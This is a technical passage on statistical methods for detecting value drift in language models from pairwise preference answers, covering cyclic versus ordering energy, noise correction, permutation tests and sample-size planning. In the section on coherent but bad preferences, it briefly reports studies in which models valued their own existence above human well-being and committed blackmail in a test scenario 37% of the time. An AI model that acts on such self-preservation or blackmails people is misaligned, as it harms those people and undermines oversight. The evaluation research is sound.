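The interpretation of the cosine also depends on the number of values. With three values, the cyclic part has only one dimension, so the cosine is always −1 or +1. With four values, two cyclic parts with unrelated random directions have a cosine above 0.8 about 10% of the time. With 16 values, the cosine between two such parts is below −0.2 or above +0.2 only about 5% of the time, so even a moderate cosine is informative.

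### Comparing a version with itself

A researcher needs to know how much the results of two tests of the same version would differ. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an early comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions reported how often the same version disagreed with itself (2.8% and 7.0%), but neither this comparison nor several later studies state the smallest change they could have detected.

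Sampling noise increases the expected energy of a difference, because squared errors can't cancel. For one pair with margin m and k independent answers, each version adds (1 − m²)/k on average. Two runs of Version 1 would therefore differ by an average energy of 0.37 with 20 answers per pair, or 0.07 with 100. With 20 answers per pair, noise would add about 0.45 to the measured difference between Versions 1 and 3, nearly as much as the real difference of 0.50.

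Tournament distance is noisy too. With 20 answers per pair and random tie-breaking, two runs of Version 1 would produce different winners between honesty and fairness 44% of the time. With 100 answers per pair, they would still do so about 27% of the time.

When the list of values is long, most of the noise looks like a change in cycles. If the test covers every pair of n values, an average of (n − 2)/n of the noise's energy falls in the cyclic part, which is half for four values and 87.5% for 16. Two runs of an unchanged model could therefore lead to a report that "most of the change was cyclic". Singh and Davidov prove a similar result for a single set of choices. As the list grows, the average squared residual approaches the true cyclic energy per pair plus the noise variance divided by the number of repeats.

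One can subtract the expected noise. For each pair and version, an unbiased estimate of it is (1 − m²)/(k − 1), where m is now the observed margin. If the margins of Versions 1 and 2 came from k = 20 answers per pair, the subtraction would reduce the energy of the difference from 1.08 to 0.69. To correct the two parts separately, one subtracts 2/n of the total noise from the ordering part and the rest from the cyclic part.

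Noise also pulls the cosine toward zero. Two runs of Version 1 would have a cosine of roughly 0.74 with 20 answers per pair and 0.94 with 100. With 20 answers per pair, two versions could therefore have a cosine of 0.75 even if the cycle is exactly the same.

### A permutation test

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of whether two sets of pairwise choices have the same win probabilities. The test does not assume transitivity. When every pair has k answers from each version, the test statistic equals k/8 times the noise-corrected energy of the difference.

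They give a fixed threshold of 11 times the number of items, but it is far too strict for a short list. With four values the threshold is 44, while the statistic for Versions 1 and 2 would average only 13.5 with 100 answers per pair. They also describe a permutation test, which sets a more suitable threshold from the data:

1. For each pair, put the answers from both versions together.
2. Randomly divide them into two groups of the original sizes, as if the version labels meant nothing.
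3. Recalculate the statistic from the new groups.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and find the share of shuffled results at least as large as the real one.

The shuffling has to stay within each pair. Mixing answers about honesty versus kindness with answers about fairness versus tradition would test a different hypothesis.

With 20 answers per pair, honesty beats kindness 14 times in Version 1 and 8 times in Version 2. Kindness beats fairness equally often, and fairness beats honesty 11 times in Version 1 and 5 times in Version 2. Only about 2.6% of shuffles give a difference this large, which is fairly good evidence of a change. The change from Version 1 to Version 3 is harder to detect, with a p-value of about 5% even at 40 answers per pair.

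The same shuffles can test the ordering and cyclic parts separately. This keeps noise in one part from hiding a change in the other, but each test needs a stricter threshold because there are two.

One answer per pair isn't enough to detect a change between two versions without further assumptions. Suppose one version is evenly split on every pair, while the other always gives the same answer to each pair but has no pattern in its preferences. With only one answer per pair, either version's answers would look like coin flips. Rastogi and colleagues prove that no test can reliably tell such versions apart from one answer per pair, but that a test is possible with two or more. The number of answers needed per pair is then inversely proportional to the number of items, if the average squared change per pair stays the same.

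Ruling out cycles by assuming weak or moderate stochastic transitivity provably doesn't reduce the number of answers needed by more than a constant factor. Assuming strong transitivity or a Bradley-Terry model might permit a better test, but the proof doesn't settle this. In simulations, the test detected changes equally well whether the choices followed a Bradley-Terry model, strong transitivity or neither.

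A high p-value isn't evidence that two versions are the same. When Rastogi and colleagues compared two consecutive seasons in four European football leagues, they got a p-value of 0.971. But any two teams met at most twice per season, so the test could easily have missed changes in particular matchups. They did find a clear difference (p = 0.003) between people's direct comparisons of items and comparisons derived from people's ratings.

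### Bootstrap intervals

A permutation test checks for evidence of a change, and a bootstrap interval estimates how large the change might be. Each bootstrap round draws k answers from the observed ones for each pair and version, allowing repeats, and then recalculates the measure of interest. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results give an approximate interval.

Resampling works well for changes in margins, scores and curls, but not for energy, because it adds more noise to data that are already noisy. With 20 answers per pair, the resampled energies between Versions 1 and 2 would average 1.45, compared with an observed energy of 1.08 and a corrected energy of 0.69. An uncorrected interval would therefore make the change look too large.

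The curl of honesty, kindness and fairness avoids this problem because it adds margins without squaring them. It falls from 0.90 in Version 1 to −0.90 in Version 2. With 20 answers per pair, the 95% interval for the change of −1.80 runs from about −2.8 to −0.8. This is stronger evidence than the permutation test gave, but only if the researcher chose the triad in advance. Sixteen values form 560 triads, and the largest change in curl among them will often look impressive by chance.

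### How many answers per pair

From Version 1 to Version 2, the probability of choosing honesty over kindness falls from 0.70 to 0.40. If each version gives k independent answers, the standard error of this change is

√(0.70 × 0.30/k + 0.40 × 0.60/k)

With 20 answers, the standard error is 0.15, so the fall of 0.30 is 2 standard errors. With 100 answers, the standard error is 0.067, and the fall is about 4.5 standard errors. Planning for a true change of 2 standard errors is risky, because a test at the 5% level would fail to detect it about half the time.

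The table gives the approximate number of answers per version needed to detect a change 80% of the time. The last column uses a threshold of 0.05/120, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 120 pairs of 16 values at or below 5%.

| Change in win probability | Testing one pair | Testing 120 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.40 | 40 | 95 |
| 0.60 to 0.40 | 95 | 230 |
| 0.55 to 0.45 | 390 | 950 |

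Identifying which pairs changed by 0.10 would thus take about 114,000 answers from each version. The permutation test for any change needs far fewer if many pairs change, because it combines their evidence. A sensible plan is to run this overall test first, collect more answers about particular pairs only if it finds a difference, and analyze those answers separately from the first ones, because the largest apparent changes are partly due to error.

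### Repeats that are not independent

These calculations treat each answer as an independent draw, so they don't apply to repeats at temperature zero. Counting 20 such repeats as independent would give a standard error close to zero and make any reversal look certain.

A temperature of zero also changes what the test measures. Suppose the win probabilities in the example are the same for every wording and order. At zero, every margin becomes +1 or −1, which makes Versions 1 and 3 identical. The energy of the difference between Versions 1 and 2 rises from 1.08 to 12. A shift in win probability from 0.51 to 0.49 would have as large an effect as one from 0.99 to 0.01. *GYROval* (2026) cites a similar warning from Miller. In an example with true-or-false answers, lowering the temperature from one to zero tripled the variance of the estimate and moved its expected value from 2/3 to 3/4.

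Answers at temperature zero can still vary for technical reasons, such as how the server groups requests. *GYROval* describes an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that when prompts were repeated exactly, about 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs were distinct, compared with 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. One-letter answers have less room to vary. According to *M-GATE* (2026), the remaining variation is limited to the few questions on which the model gives two options nearly equal probability. Such variation indicates a near-tie, but its frequency isn't a good estimate of the win probability.

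Reading the probability of each answer directly from the model removes sampling noise, but a second run is still useful. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these probabilities also vary between runs. The variation was negligible near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, the range that includes most close choices.

Even at higher temperatures, answers to the same wording can be correlated. If the answers about a pair have a correlation of 0.10, then 20 of them carry as much information as about 7 independent ones, and 100 as much as about 9. The fall from 0.70 to 0.40 would then be only 1.2 standard errors with 20 answers and 1.4 with 100. The loss of precision is smaller if the wordings affect both versions in the same way, because those effects cancel in the difference.

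The remedy is to use more wordings, not more repeats of each. Rastogi and colleagues deal with a related problem in data where each person ranks several items. Comparisons from the same ranking depend on one another, so their test shuffles whole rankings between the groups. The equivalent for a language model is to exchange the version labels for all the answers to a wording at once. This tests whether the change would extend to other wordings, but with too few wordings the p-value can't be small. Five wordings allow only 32 ways of assigning the labels. Exchanging all the labels leaves the energy unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. With ten wordings, it is 0.2%.

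Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that an average win probability and an average strength of preference can favor different options. Averaging over wordings has this limitation however much data is collected. For example, suppose the log-odds of choosing honesty over kindness are −1.2 in two wordings and +5 in a third. The average log-odds are +0.87, which favors honesty, but the model chooses honesty only 48.5% of the time. The change between two versions could therefore be positive on one measure and negative on the other. The margins used here measure how often the model makes each choice, so a change in them isn't necessarily a change in average strength of preference.

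### Missing and mismatched pairs

The difference between two versions can be split into a change in scores and a change in cycles only if both versions answered the same pairs and the fit gives each pair the same weight in both. Jiang and colleagues weight each pair by its number of comparisons, so repeating a pair more often for one version than for the other can also change the scores. Using the same weights for both versions avoids this.

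An unchanged model can appear to have changed if two tests of it use different pairs. If a second test of Version 1 leaves out the fairness–honesty pair, the least-squares score for honesty rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and the score for fairness falls from 0.10 to −0.05. The scores for kindness and tradition stay the same.

Mazeika and colleagues' method for choosing pairs makes such mismatches likely. It starts with random pairs and then favors pairs whose options look close based on the model's own answers, so two versions will usually get different lists of pairs.

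Comparing only the pairs that appear in both lists can leave very little data. If each version answers a random 40% of the 120 pairs among 16 values, they share about 19 pairs, and only about two of the 560 triads have all three pairs answered by both versions. It is better to combine the lists, leave out any answers that the fitted model predicted, and ask each version about the pairs it has not answered.

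The comparison should also use new answers for the pairs the method selected. A pair with a true win probability of 0.60 may have looked close because its answers happened to split 5 to 5. It will probably look less close on a second test, even if the model hasn't changed. Asking both versions again after the list of pairs is final removes this bias.

A fixed list can still omit some pairs, but it should include complete triads among the values of most interest. Singh and Davidov state that their test can detect a cyclic part only if the data include all three pairs of an inconsistent triad. This is slightly too strict, because the harmonic part can be detected without a complete triad. But a change in the cycle of honesty, kindness and fairness is easy to miss or misread if one of its three pairs is absent.

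### A series of versions

Comparing each version only with its predecessor can miss gradual change. Suppose the change from Version 1 to Version 2 happened in three equal steps. Each step would have an energy of 0.12, a ninth of the total, because energy depends on the square of the change. With 20 answers per pair, two runs of the same version differ by 0.37 on average, so each step would probably go unnoticed. Also comparing every version with a fixed baseline makes the accumulated change easier to detect.

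Repeated comparisons also produce more false alarms. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure that tests a model against a baseline after each batch of prompts and stops at the first significant result. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The significance threshold should account for the planned number of tests.

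Change-point methods instead use the whole series of comparisons to estimate when the preferences changed. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, divide the series into periods and fit a Bradley-Terry model to each one. More periods always improve the fit, so the method penalizes each period and chooses the division with the best fit after the penalty. In a simulation with ten items, three changes and 500 comparisons between changes, it found the correct number of changes in all 100 trials. The estimated times were off by an average of about nine comparisons.

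The method also divided 36 seasons of professional basketball into eight periods. One begins partway through the 1991 season, when the Chicago Bulls became dominant, and another in 1998, when Michael Jordan retired. It is encouraging that these dates coincide with known events, but the sport has so many memorable events that many other dates could too.

*Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) tracks gradual changes in Bradley-Terry scores and offers guarantees even when the model is wrong. However, its method can't detect that the cycle reversed between Version 1 and Version 2, because both versions have the same scores.

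A simple alternative is to keep the penalty but estimate a separate win probability for each pair in each period. For two versions and four values, a split adds six probabilities. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common choice, the penalty for the split is three times the natural logarithm of the total number of answers. With 20 answers per pair from each version, separating Version 1 from Version 2 improves the log-likelihood by 5.6, less than the penalty of 16.4, so the method misses the change. With 100 answers, the improvement is 28.0 and the penalty is 21.3, so the method detects it. Ten versions can be divided into consecutive periods in only 512 ways, few enough to check them all.

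Singh and Davidov instead test each of nine basketball seasons for a cyclic part and measure how much the sets of teams involved in cycles overlap between seasons. They divide the number of teams in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.62 between the first two seasons but only 0.13 between 2018–19 and 2024–25. They found 12 of the 30 teams in cycles in 2023–24, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.25. The measure depends on which teams take part in cycles but not on the direction of the cycles, so it would be 1 for Versions 1 and 2, whose cosine is −1.

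The release dates of most versions are known, so change-point methods are most useful when a provider may have updated a hosted model without renaming it. Checks that use fewer tokens can show when to repeat the full test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests one token at a time and uses a permutation test to compare the log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts on which the most likely tokens are tied and looks for an answer that one model gives and the other never does. Both methods can detect an update that has no effect on the model's choices between values, so a positive result is a reason to measure the margins again but does not show that they have changed.

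## Deciding whether a change in the cyclic share is drift

It would be convenient to follow a single number, the cyclic share, from one version to the next. The imaginary model shows how badly that can go wrong:

| Version | Majorities that differ from Version 1 | Ordering energy | Cyclic energy | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | – | 2.00 | 0.27 | 11.9% |
| Version 2 | 3 of 6 | 2.00 | 0.27 | 11.9% |
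| Version 3 | 0 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 35.1% |

Half of the majorities reverse between Versions 1 and 2, but the cyclic share stays the same because squaring the residuals removes their signs. In Version 3, no majority reverses and the cyclic part is unchanged, but the share almost triples because the ordering part has lost three quarters of its energy.

Value drift is any change in a model's preferences beyond what repeating the measurement would show, so Versions 2 and 3 have both drifted from Version 1. If the two tests are comparable and there is no sampling noise, a change in the cyclic share means that some margins changed. It doesn't show which ones, and an unchanged share is not evidence that the preferences are stable.

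### What can move the share

Each row below changes one thing about Version 1 or about how researchers test it, still without sampling noise:

| Change | Ordering energy | Cyclic energy | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.27 | 11.9% |
| All margins halved | 0.50 | 0.07 | 11.9% |
| Half of the honesty–tradition questions refused | 1.29 | 0.37 | 22.3% |
| Indifference between honesty and tradition | 0.79 | 0.68 | 46.2% |
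| Temperature of zero | 3.00 | 3.00 | 50.0% |
| Cycle removed, scores kept | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |

Weakening every preference by the same factor does not change the cyclic share, because the cyclic and ordering parts shrink in the same proportion. This would happen if a new version answered "A" half the time regardless of the options. The share rises in Version 3 because only the ordering part weakened.

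Indifference on a single pair can have a much larger effect. If the model became indifferent between honesty and tradition, it would still strongly prefer kindness and fairness to tradition. No set of scores can fit all of these preferences, so the misfit goes into the cyclic part.

A scoring rule can produce the same effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) keeps unparseable answers and counts each as half a vote for each option. Under that rule, if a version began refusing half of the questions about honesty and tradition, its margin on that pair would fall from 0.90 to 0.45 and its cyclic share would nearly double, even if its remaining answers were the same as before. Dropping the refusals would avoid this but leave fewer answers for that pair.

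Forced choice also hides real indifference. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers, Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time in some tests, while Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends". "Equal Preference" suggests a true margin near zero, while "Depends" suggests a preference that varies with the context. Asking again with neutral answers allowed is an easy way to check any pair whose margin has fallen close to zero.

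The temperature row assumes that the win probabilities are the same for every wording and order, in which case all three versions would have a share of 50%. A correlation between fitted scores would barely reveal such a change. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's mean utilities correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. Other settings also matter. For example, Ajayi and colleagues got quite different coherence results from the same model with reasoning on and off. Switching from margins to log-odds lowers the shares to 8.0% for Versions 1 and 2 and 33.9% for Version 3, so the rise in Version 3 appears on both scales.

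If the model uses a mixture of orderings, new weights can change the cyclic share while the cyclic part stays the same. The three orderings in the earlier example (H-K-F, K-F-H and F-H-K) always give a curl of exactly 1, whatever their weights. Moving from equal weights to 55%, 25% and 20% lowers the share from 100% to 54%. The whole drop comes from the ordering part that the new weights add. The cyclic part changes only if weight moves to one of the other three orderings.

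In the remaining case, the one people usually have in mind, the model gains or loses cyclic preferences while its scores don't change. An example is the change from the last row of the table to the first.

### How noise inflates the share

In a long list, most of the sampling noise falls in the cyclic part, both for a single version and for the difference between two. Suppose an error shifts the margin of value i over value j by e. Scores are average margins, so i's score rises by e/n and j's falls by e/n. The ordering part's energy is n times the sum of the squared scores, so the error by itself has energy n × 2(e/n)² = 2e²/n in that part. The error's total energy is e², and the two parts are orthogonal, so the remaining (n − 2)/n of it is in the cyclic part.

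With k independent answers per pair, the average squared error of a margin is again (1 − m²)/k, and adding up the pairs gives

expected false cyclic energy = (n − 2)/n × Σ (1 − m²)/k

For Version 1, the sum of 1 − m² over the six pairs is 6 − 2.27 = 3.73. With 20 answers per pair, the false cyclic energy is ½ × 3.73/20 ≈ 0.093, about a third of the true value of 0.27.

The effect on the share is largest when preferences are weak or the list is long. The figures below are approximate because they divide the expected cyclic energy by the expected total. The 16 values have evenly spaced scores and no cyclic part.

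| Case | True share | Measured with 100 answers per pair | Measured with 20 answers per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 11.9% | 12.5% | 14.8% |
| Version 1, all margins halved | 11.9% | 15.2% | 24.2% |
| Version 3 | 35.1% | 36.0% | 38.9% |
| 16 values, largest margin 0.90 | 0% | 4.3% | 17.9% |
| 16 values, largest margin 0.30 | 0% | 30.7% | 63.9% |
| 50 values, coin flips | Undefined | 96% | 96% |

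A developer who cut the repeats from 100 to 20 to save money could see the share for 16 values rise from 4% to 18% with no change in the model. If the model also became less decisive, the share could pass 60% even without any cyclic preferences. If the answers for 50 values were coin flips, the expected share would be 48/50 = 96% however many answers one collected, because more answers shrink the cyclic and non-cyclic parts equally.

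The noise correction for differences between versions works here too. If N is the sum of (1 − m²)/(k − 1) over all pairs, then

corrected share = (cyclic energy − (n − 2)/n × N) / (total energy − N)

If Version 1's win probabilities were observed from 20 answers per pair, N would be 3.73/19 ≈ 0.196 and the corrected share would be (0.27 − 0.098)/(2.27 − 0.196) ≈ 8.3%. The corrected cyclic energy can be negative when the true value is near zero. Reporting the negative value is better than rounding it up to zero, because rounding brings back some of the bias. If the corrected total is close to zero, the share is meaningless and only the energies are worth reporting.

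The formula needs at least two answers per pair, because with only one, every margin is +1 or −1 and N can't be calculated. Singh and Davidov note that a test then requires outside information, such as the size of the noise or which items are likely to be in cycles.

It also assumes independent answers, which is often wrong for repeats of the same wording. One fix is to run the test twice with different wordings, split each run's margins separately, and multiply the two residuals for each pair. If the errors in the two runs are independent, the sum of these products has no noise bias and can replace the cyclic energy. The sum of the products of the two runs' margins can likewise replace the total energy.

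None of this removes the random variation in the measured share. Its standard deviation is roughly 8 percentage points for Version 1 and nearly 20 for Version 3 with 20 answers per pair, and about 4 and 10 with 100 answers. The share is a ratio of two noisy quantities, and small errors change it a lot when the ordering part is weak. With 20 answers per pair, even the apparent jump from 11.9% to 35.1% would be only a little over one standard error.

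### Why a change in the share might still matter

The best reason to watch the cyclic share is that a model's values may become more coherent as they consolidate. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the fall in cycles among larger models as a sign that value systems are emerging. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks or questions and then carry out their choice. The more capable models again had fewer cycles, and their preferences were stronger.

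But those two findings may be largely one finding, because stronger preferences produce fewer accidental cycles. Several of the models also had a large bias toward one position. Wang and colleagues removed that bias from their measure of preference strength by using fitted scores, but this doesn't correct cycles among the raw choices. A model that favors "A" will produce extra cycles if each pair appears in only one random order. The comparison is also between different models, so it doesn't show what happens as one model develops. A falling share is similarly ambiguous, since the model may have resolved a conflict between its values, or it may just follow the old ordering more decisively, which would reduce accidental cycles and leave the others unchanged.

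Cycles can also matter in themselves. Wang and colleagues mention that unstable preferences could expose AI systems to Dutch books, sets of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. A model that would pay a little to swap fairness for kindness, kindness for honesty and honesty for fairness could end up where it started with less money. But the warning sign for this is a majority cycle, which the tournament shows directly.

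Conflicts between stages of training could plausibly create new cycles. For example, a model might rank kindness above fairness and fairness above honesty, and later training might teach it to prefer honesty to kindness, using examples that never mention fairness. If the other two preferences don't change, the three form a cycle. A rise in the cyclic part would then be an early sign that a later stage had only partly overwritten an earlier one.

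There is evidence that training stages conflict. Brazilek and Seawell (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, found that post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, weakened compassion values learned in an earlier stage, by an amount that depended on the subject. However, *Value Drifts* (2025) found almost no change in models' stances on topics such as abortion when training on preference data followed supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). This held for three training algorithms and two common datasets. Neither result is about cycles. If one value weakens equally against all the others, only the ordering part changes.

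### Coherent preferences can be bad ones

A fall in the cyclic share is no reassurance about which values a model holds, because a model with a share of zero can still rank the worst value first. If every margin changed sign, so that the model rejected everything it used to choose, the share would stay the same. In one study, Mazeika and colleagues found both growing coherence and models that valued their own existence above human well-being.

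*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which coherence fell while behavior improved. The researchers took what one copy of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model had learned from documents about good values and added it to another copy. In a test scenario that tempts models to commit blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 37% to 1.2%, and the average on three other alignment tests rose from 93 to 98. A measure of how decisive the model's preferences were fell from 62 to 54. That measure is not the cyclic share, but someone who treated lower coherence as a warning would have preferred the original model, which committed blackmail more often.

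The cyclic share can also stay steady while the values involved in cycles change. Singh and Davidov found a significant cyclic part in all nine basketball seasons they tested, but a team involved in cycles in one season had only a 51% chance of being involved in the next, compared with 39% for the other teams. Some of that turnover is probably noise, because teams play each other only a few times per season.

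### Coherence during training and in long contexts

Several studies track preference coherence through training, mostly with a measure called *μ-decisiveness*. To compute it, researchers fit the Thurstonian model, predict the win probability for every pair, and average the absolute margins. The scale runs from 0 to 100, where 0 means the AI model is indifferent between the options in every pair.

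The fitted model has a single mean score per option, so decisiveness mainly measures how strong the ordering is. If we use least-squares differences instead of a Thurstonian fit, Versions 1 and 2 both have a decisiveness of 47, and Version 3 has 23. Decisiveness would therefore detect the weakening in Version 3 but not the reversed cycle in Version 2.

Nutter and colleagues measured the cyclic share before and after using invented documents to teach models a hidden trait, such as an unusual concern for animal welfare. They compared training the finished assistant directly with a method they call *grafting*, which trains a version from before post-training and adds the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant.

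| Model | Before | Trained after post-training | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |
| OLMo-3-32B Instruct | 61.3 | 31.9 to 44.2 | 63.4 |
| OLMo-3-32B Think | 33.2 | 18.0 to 21.6 | 35.3 |

(The ranges for OLMo cover training at three different checkpoints, which are saved stages of a model's training.)

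Both columns used the same documents, so much of the lost decisiveness must come from how the model learned the trait rather than the trait itself. Grafted models sometimes showed the trait less strongly, which could explain part of the gap. But in a separate experiment with false facts, the researchers matched the two methods on how firmly the model believed the facts, and the gap remained (33.1 against 60.1, down from 65.3).

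Ordinary fine-tuning could therefore halve the strength of a model's preferences as a side effect. If the cyclic part shrinks in proportion, the true share stays the same, but otherwise it rises, as in Version 3. We can't tell which happened from decisiveness alone. Nutter and colleagues similarly say that training may legitimately shift what a model prefers, and they treat the consistency of those preferences as a separate matter.

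The amount of post-training also seems to matter a great deal. The released Qwen3-14B scored 65.3, but a version the researchers post-trained from the same base on only 200,000 examples scored 18. The two OLMo branches also share an origin but have very different scores, 61.3 and 33.2. I would be careful with that comparison, because the researchers suspected that the Think branch's chat format distorted its results on a related test, and it could have distorted its decisiveness score too.

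Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports a similar pattern across a wider set of models deliberately given some flaw or character. Almost all were less decisive than the models they came from, including many that still did well on MMLU. Readers disagreed about how much damage this showed. One thought decisiveness might reflect something real but found the other evidence weak. A developer of some of the models said those models had been trained without reasoning and in a new chat format, which probably explained the broken reasoning Arcadia saw. A format mismatch could also make a model's choices noisier, so it is worth ruling out before blaming the training.

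Preferences could also drift within a single long conversation. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by placing their questions after software engineering material, such as code and descriptions of bugs. They measured the mean utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes at ten points as the material got longer. The utilities hardly moved, with fitted slopes between −0.06 and 0.07 for GPT-4o-mini.

This is decent evidence that irrelevant technical text doesn't disturb the overall ordering, at least for those seven outcomes. But the check could not have detected a change like the one from Version 1 to Version 2, which leaves every score the same. More relevant text may also have a larger effect. When Song and colleagues showed models a record of their own recent choices, far fewer sets of choices fit a mixture of orderings.

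None of these studies appears to track the cyclic share across versions. Nobody yet knows how much it normally varies between releases, so there is no established threshold for an unusual change.

### Reading a change in both parts

The two parts are more informative than their ratio. In the table below, "unchanged" means that the permutation test for that part found no difference, and all shares are corrected.

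| Ordering part | Cyclic part | Share | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Same | No change detected | Work out the smallest change the test could have found |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Up or down | Noise, or a difference between the tests | Compare repeats, pairs, temperature and the treatment of refusals |
| Weaker, same order | Unchanged | Up | Less decisive ordering, as in Version 3 | Allow neutral answers; look for damage from fine-tuning |
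| Stronger, same order | Unchanged | Down | More decisive ordering, not fewer cycles | Compare temperature and reasoning settings |
| Scaled up or down | Scaled by the same factor | Same | A general change in decisiveness | Look at each order of the options for a habit of answering "A" |
| Values change places | Unchanged | Any | New priorities | Find the scores that moved and compare Kemeny orderings |
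| Unchanged | Reversed, or involves other values | Same | Different cyclic preferences, as in Version 2 | Collect new answers for the triads whose curl changed most |
| Unchanged | Larger | Up | Scores describe the choices less well | Look for majority cycles, then test for uneven noise, letter preferences and mixtures |
| Unchanged | Smaller | Down | Weaker cyclic preferences | See which way the circular choices settled |
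| Changed | Changed | Any | Several changes at once | Report both parts and go through the pairs |

If both tests used the same pairs and scale, the result in the second row could not occur without noise, because the share is calculated from the two parts. When it does occur, it is sensible to distrust the share.

Rows in which only the strength of preferences changes are worth labeling separately, for example as "change in decisiveness". They still count as drift if they pass the checks, but a reader told that a model's values have drifted will probably assume that its priorities have changed, which isn't true of Version 3.

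### Testing the procedure with planted changes

Before relying on this table, one should find out how often it gives the right answer when the answer is known. Chawla and colleagues tested their mixture model on simulated data with known orderings, and the same idea works here:

1. Take the measured win probabilities of a real model on 16 values and treat them as the truth.
2. Make altered copies. One halves the ordering part, one reverses the cyclic part, one swaps two values, one adds a cycle to a single triad, and one shrinks every margin by 30%.
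3. Make other copies in which only the test changes, with fewer repeats, refusals counted as split votes, or a preference for certain option letters. Include an exact copy too.
4. Simulate answers for the original and each copy, with 20, 40 and 100 answers per pair. Do this once with independent answers and once with a correlation of 0.10 between answers about the same pair.
5. Fix all thresholds, run the whole procedure 1,000 times for each case, and record which row of the table it picks.

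The false alarm rate is how often the procedure reports a change in values for the exact copy or for the copies in which only the test changed. If the true rate is 5%, the rate measured over 1,000 runs will be within about 1.4 percentage points of it 95% of the time. The other copies show how often the procedure finds a real change and how often it puts that change in the wrong row.

Suppose a test raises an alarm whenever the uncorrected share moves by more than 10 percentage points. In a rough calculation for the imaginary model, with 20 answers per pair, two runs of Version 1 would set off the alarm about 40% of the time. A comparison of Versions 1 and 2 would also set it off about 40% of the time, so the alarm can't detect the reversed cycle. For Version 3, it would go off about 80% of the time. With 100 answers per pair, the false alarm rate and the detection rate for Version 2 both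 fall to about 7%.

Simulated answers are less messy than real ones, so a second stage should deliberately introduce changes into an actual model. Mazeika and colleagues used a suitable method. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They trained it on a probability for each pair, not a score for each outcome, so one could use the same method to try to teach a model a cycle.

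This stage needs a control model that gets the same amount of training toward its own existing win probabilities. Otherwise, the general loss of decisiveness that often follows fine-tuning could be mistaken for the planted change. Training may also affect pairs nobody meant to alter. With an open-weight model, researchers can determine what changed by reading the answer probabilities directly for every pair, wording and order. They can then give only sampled answers to an analyst who doesn't know which model is which.
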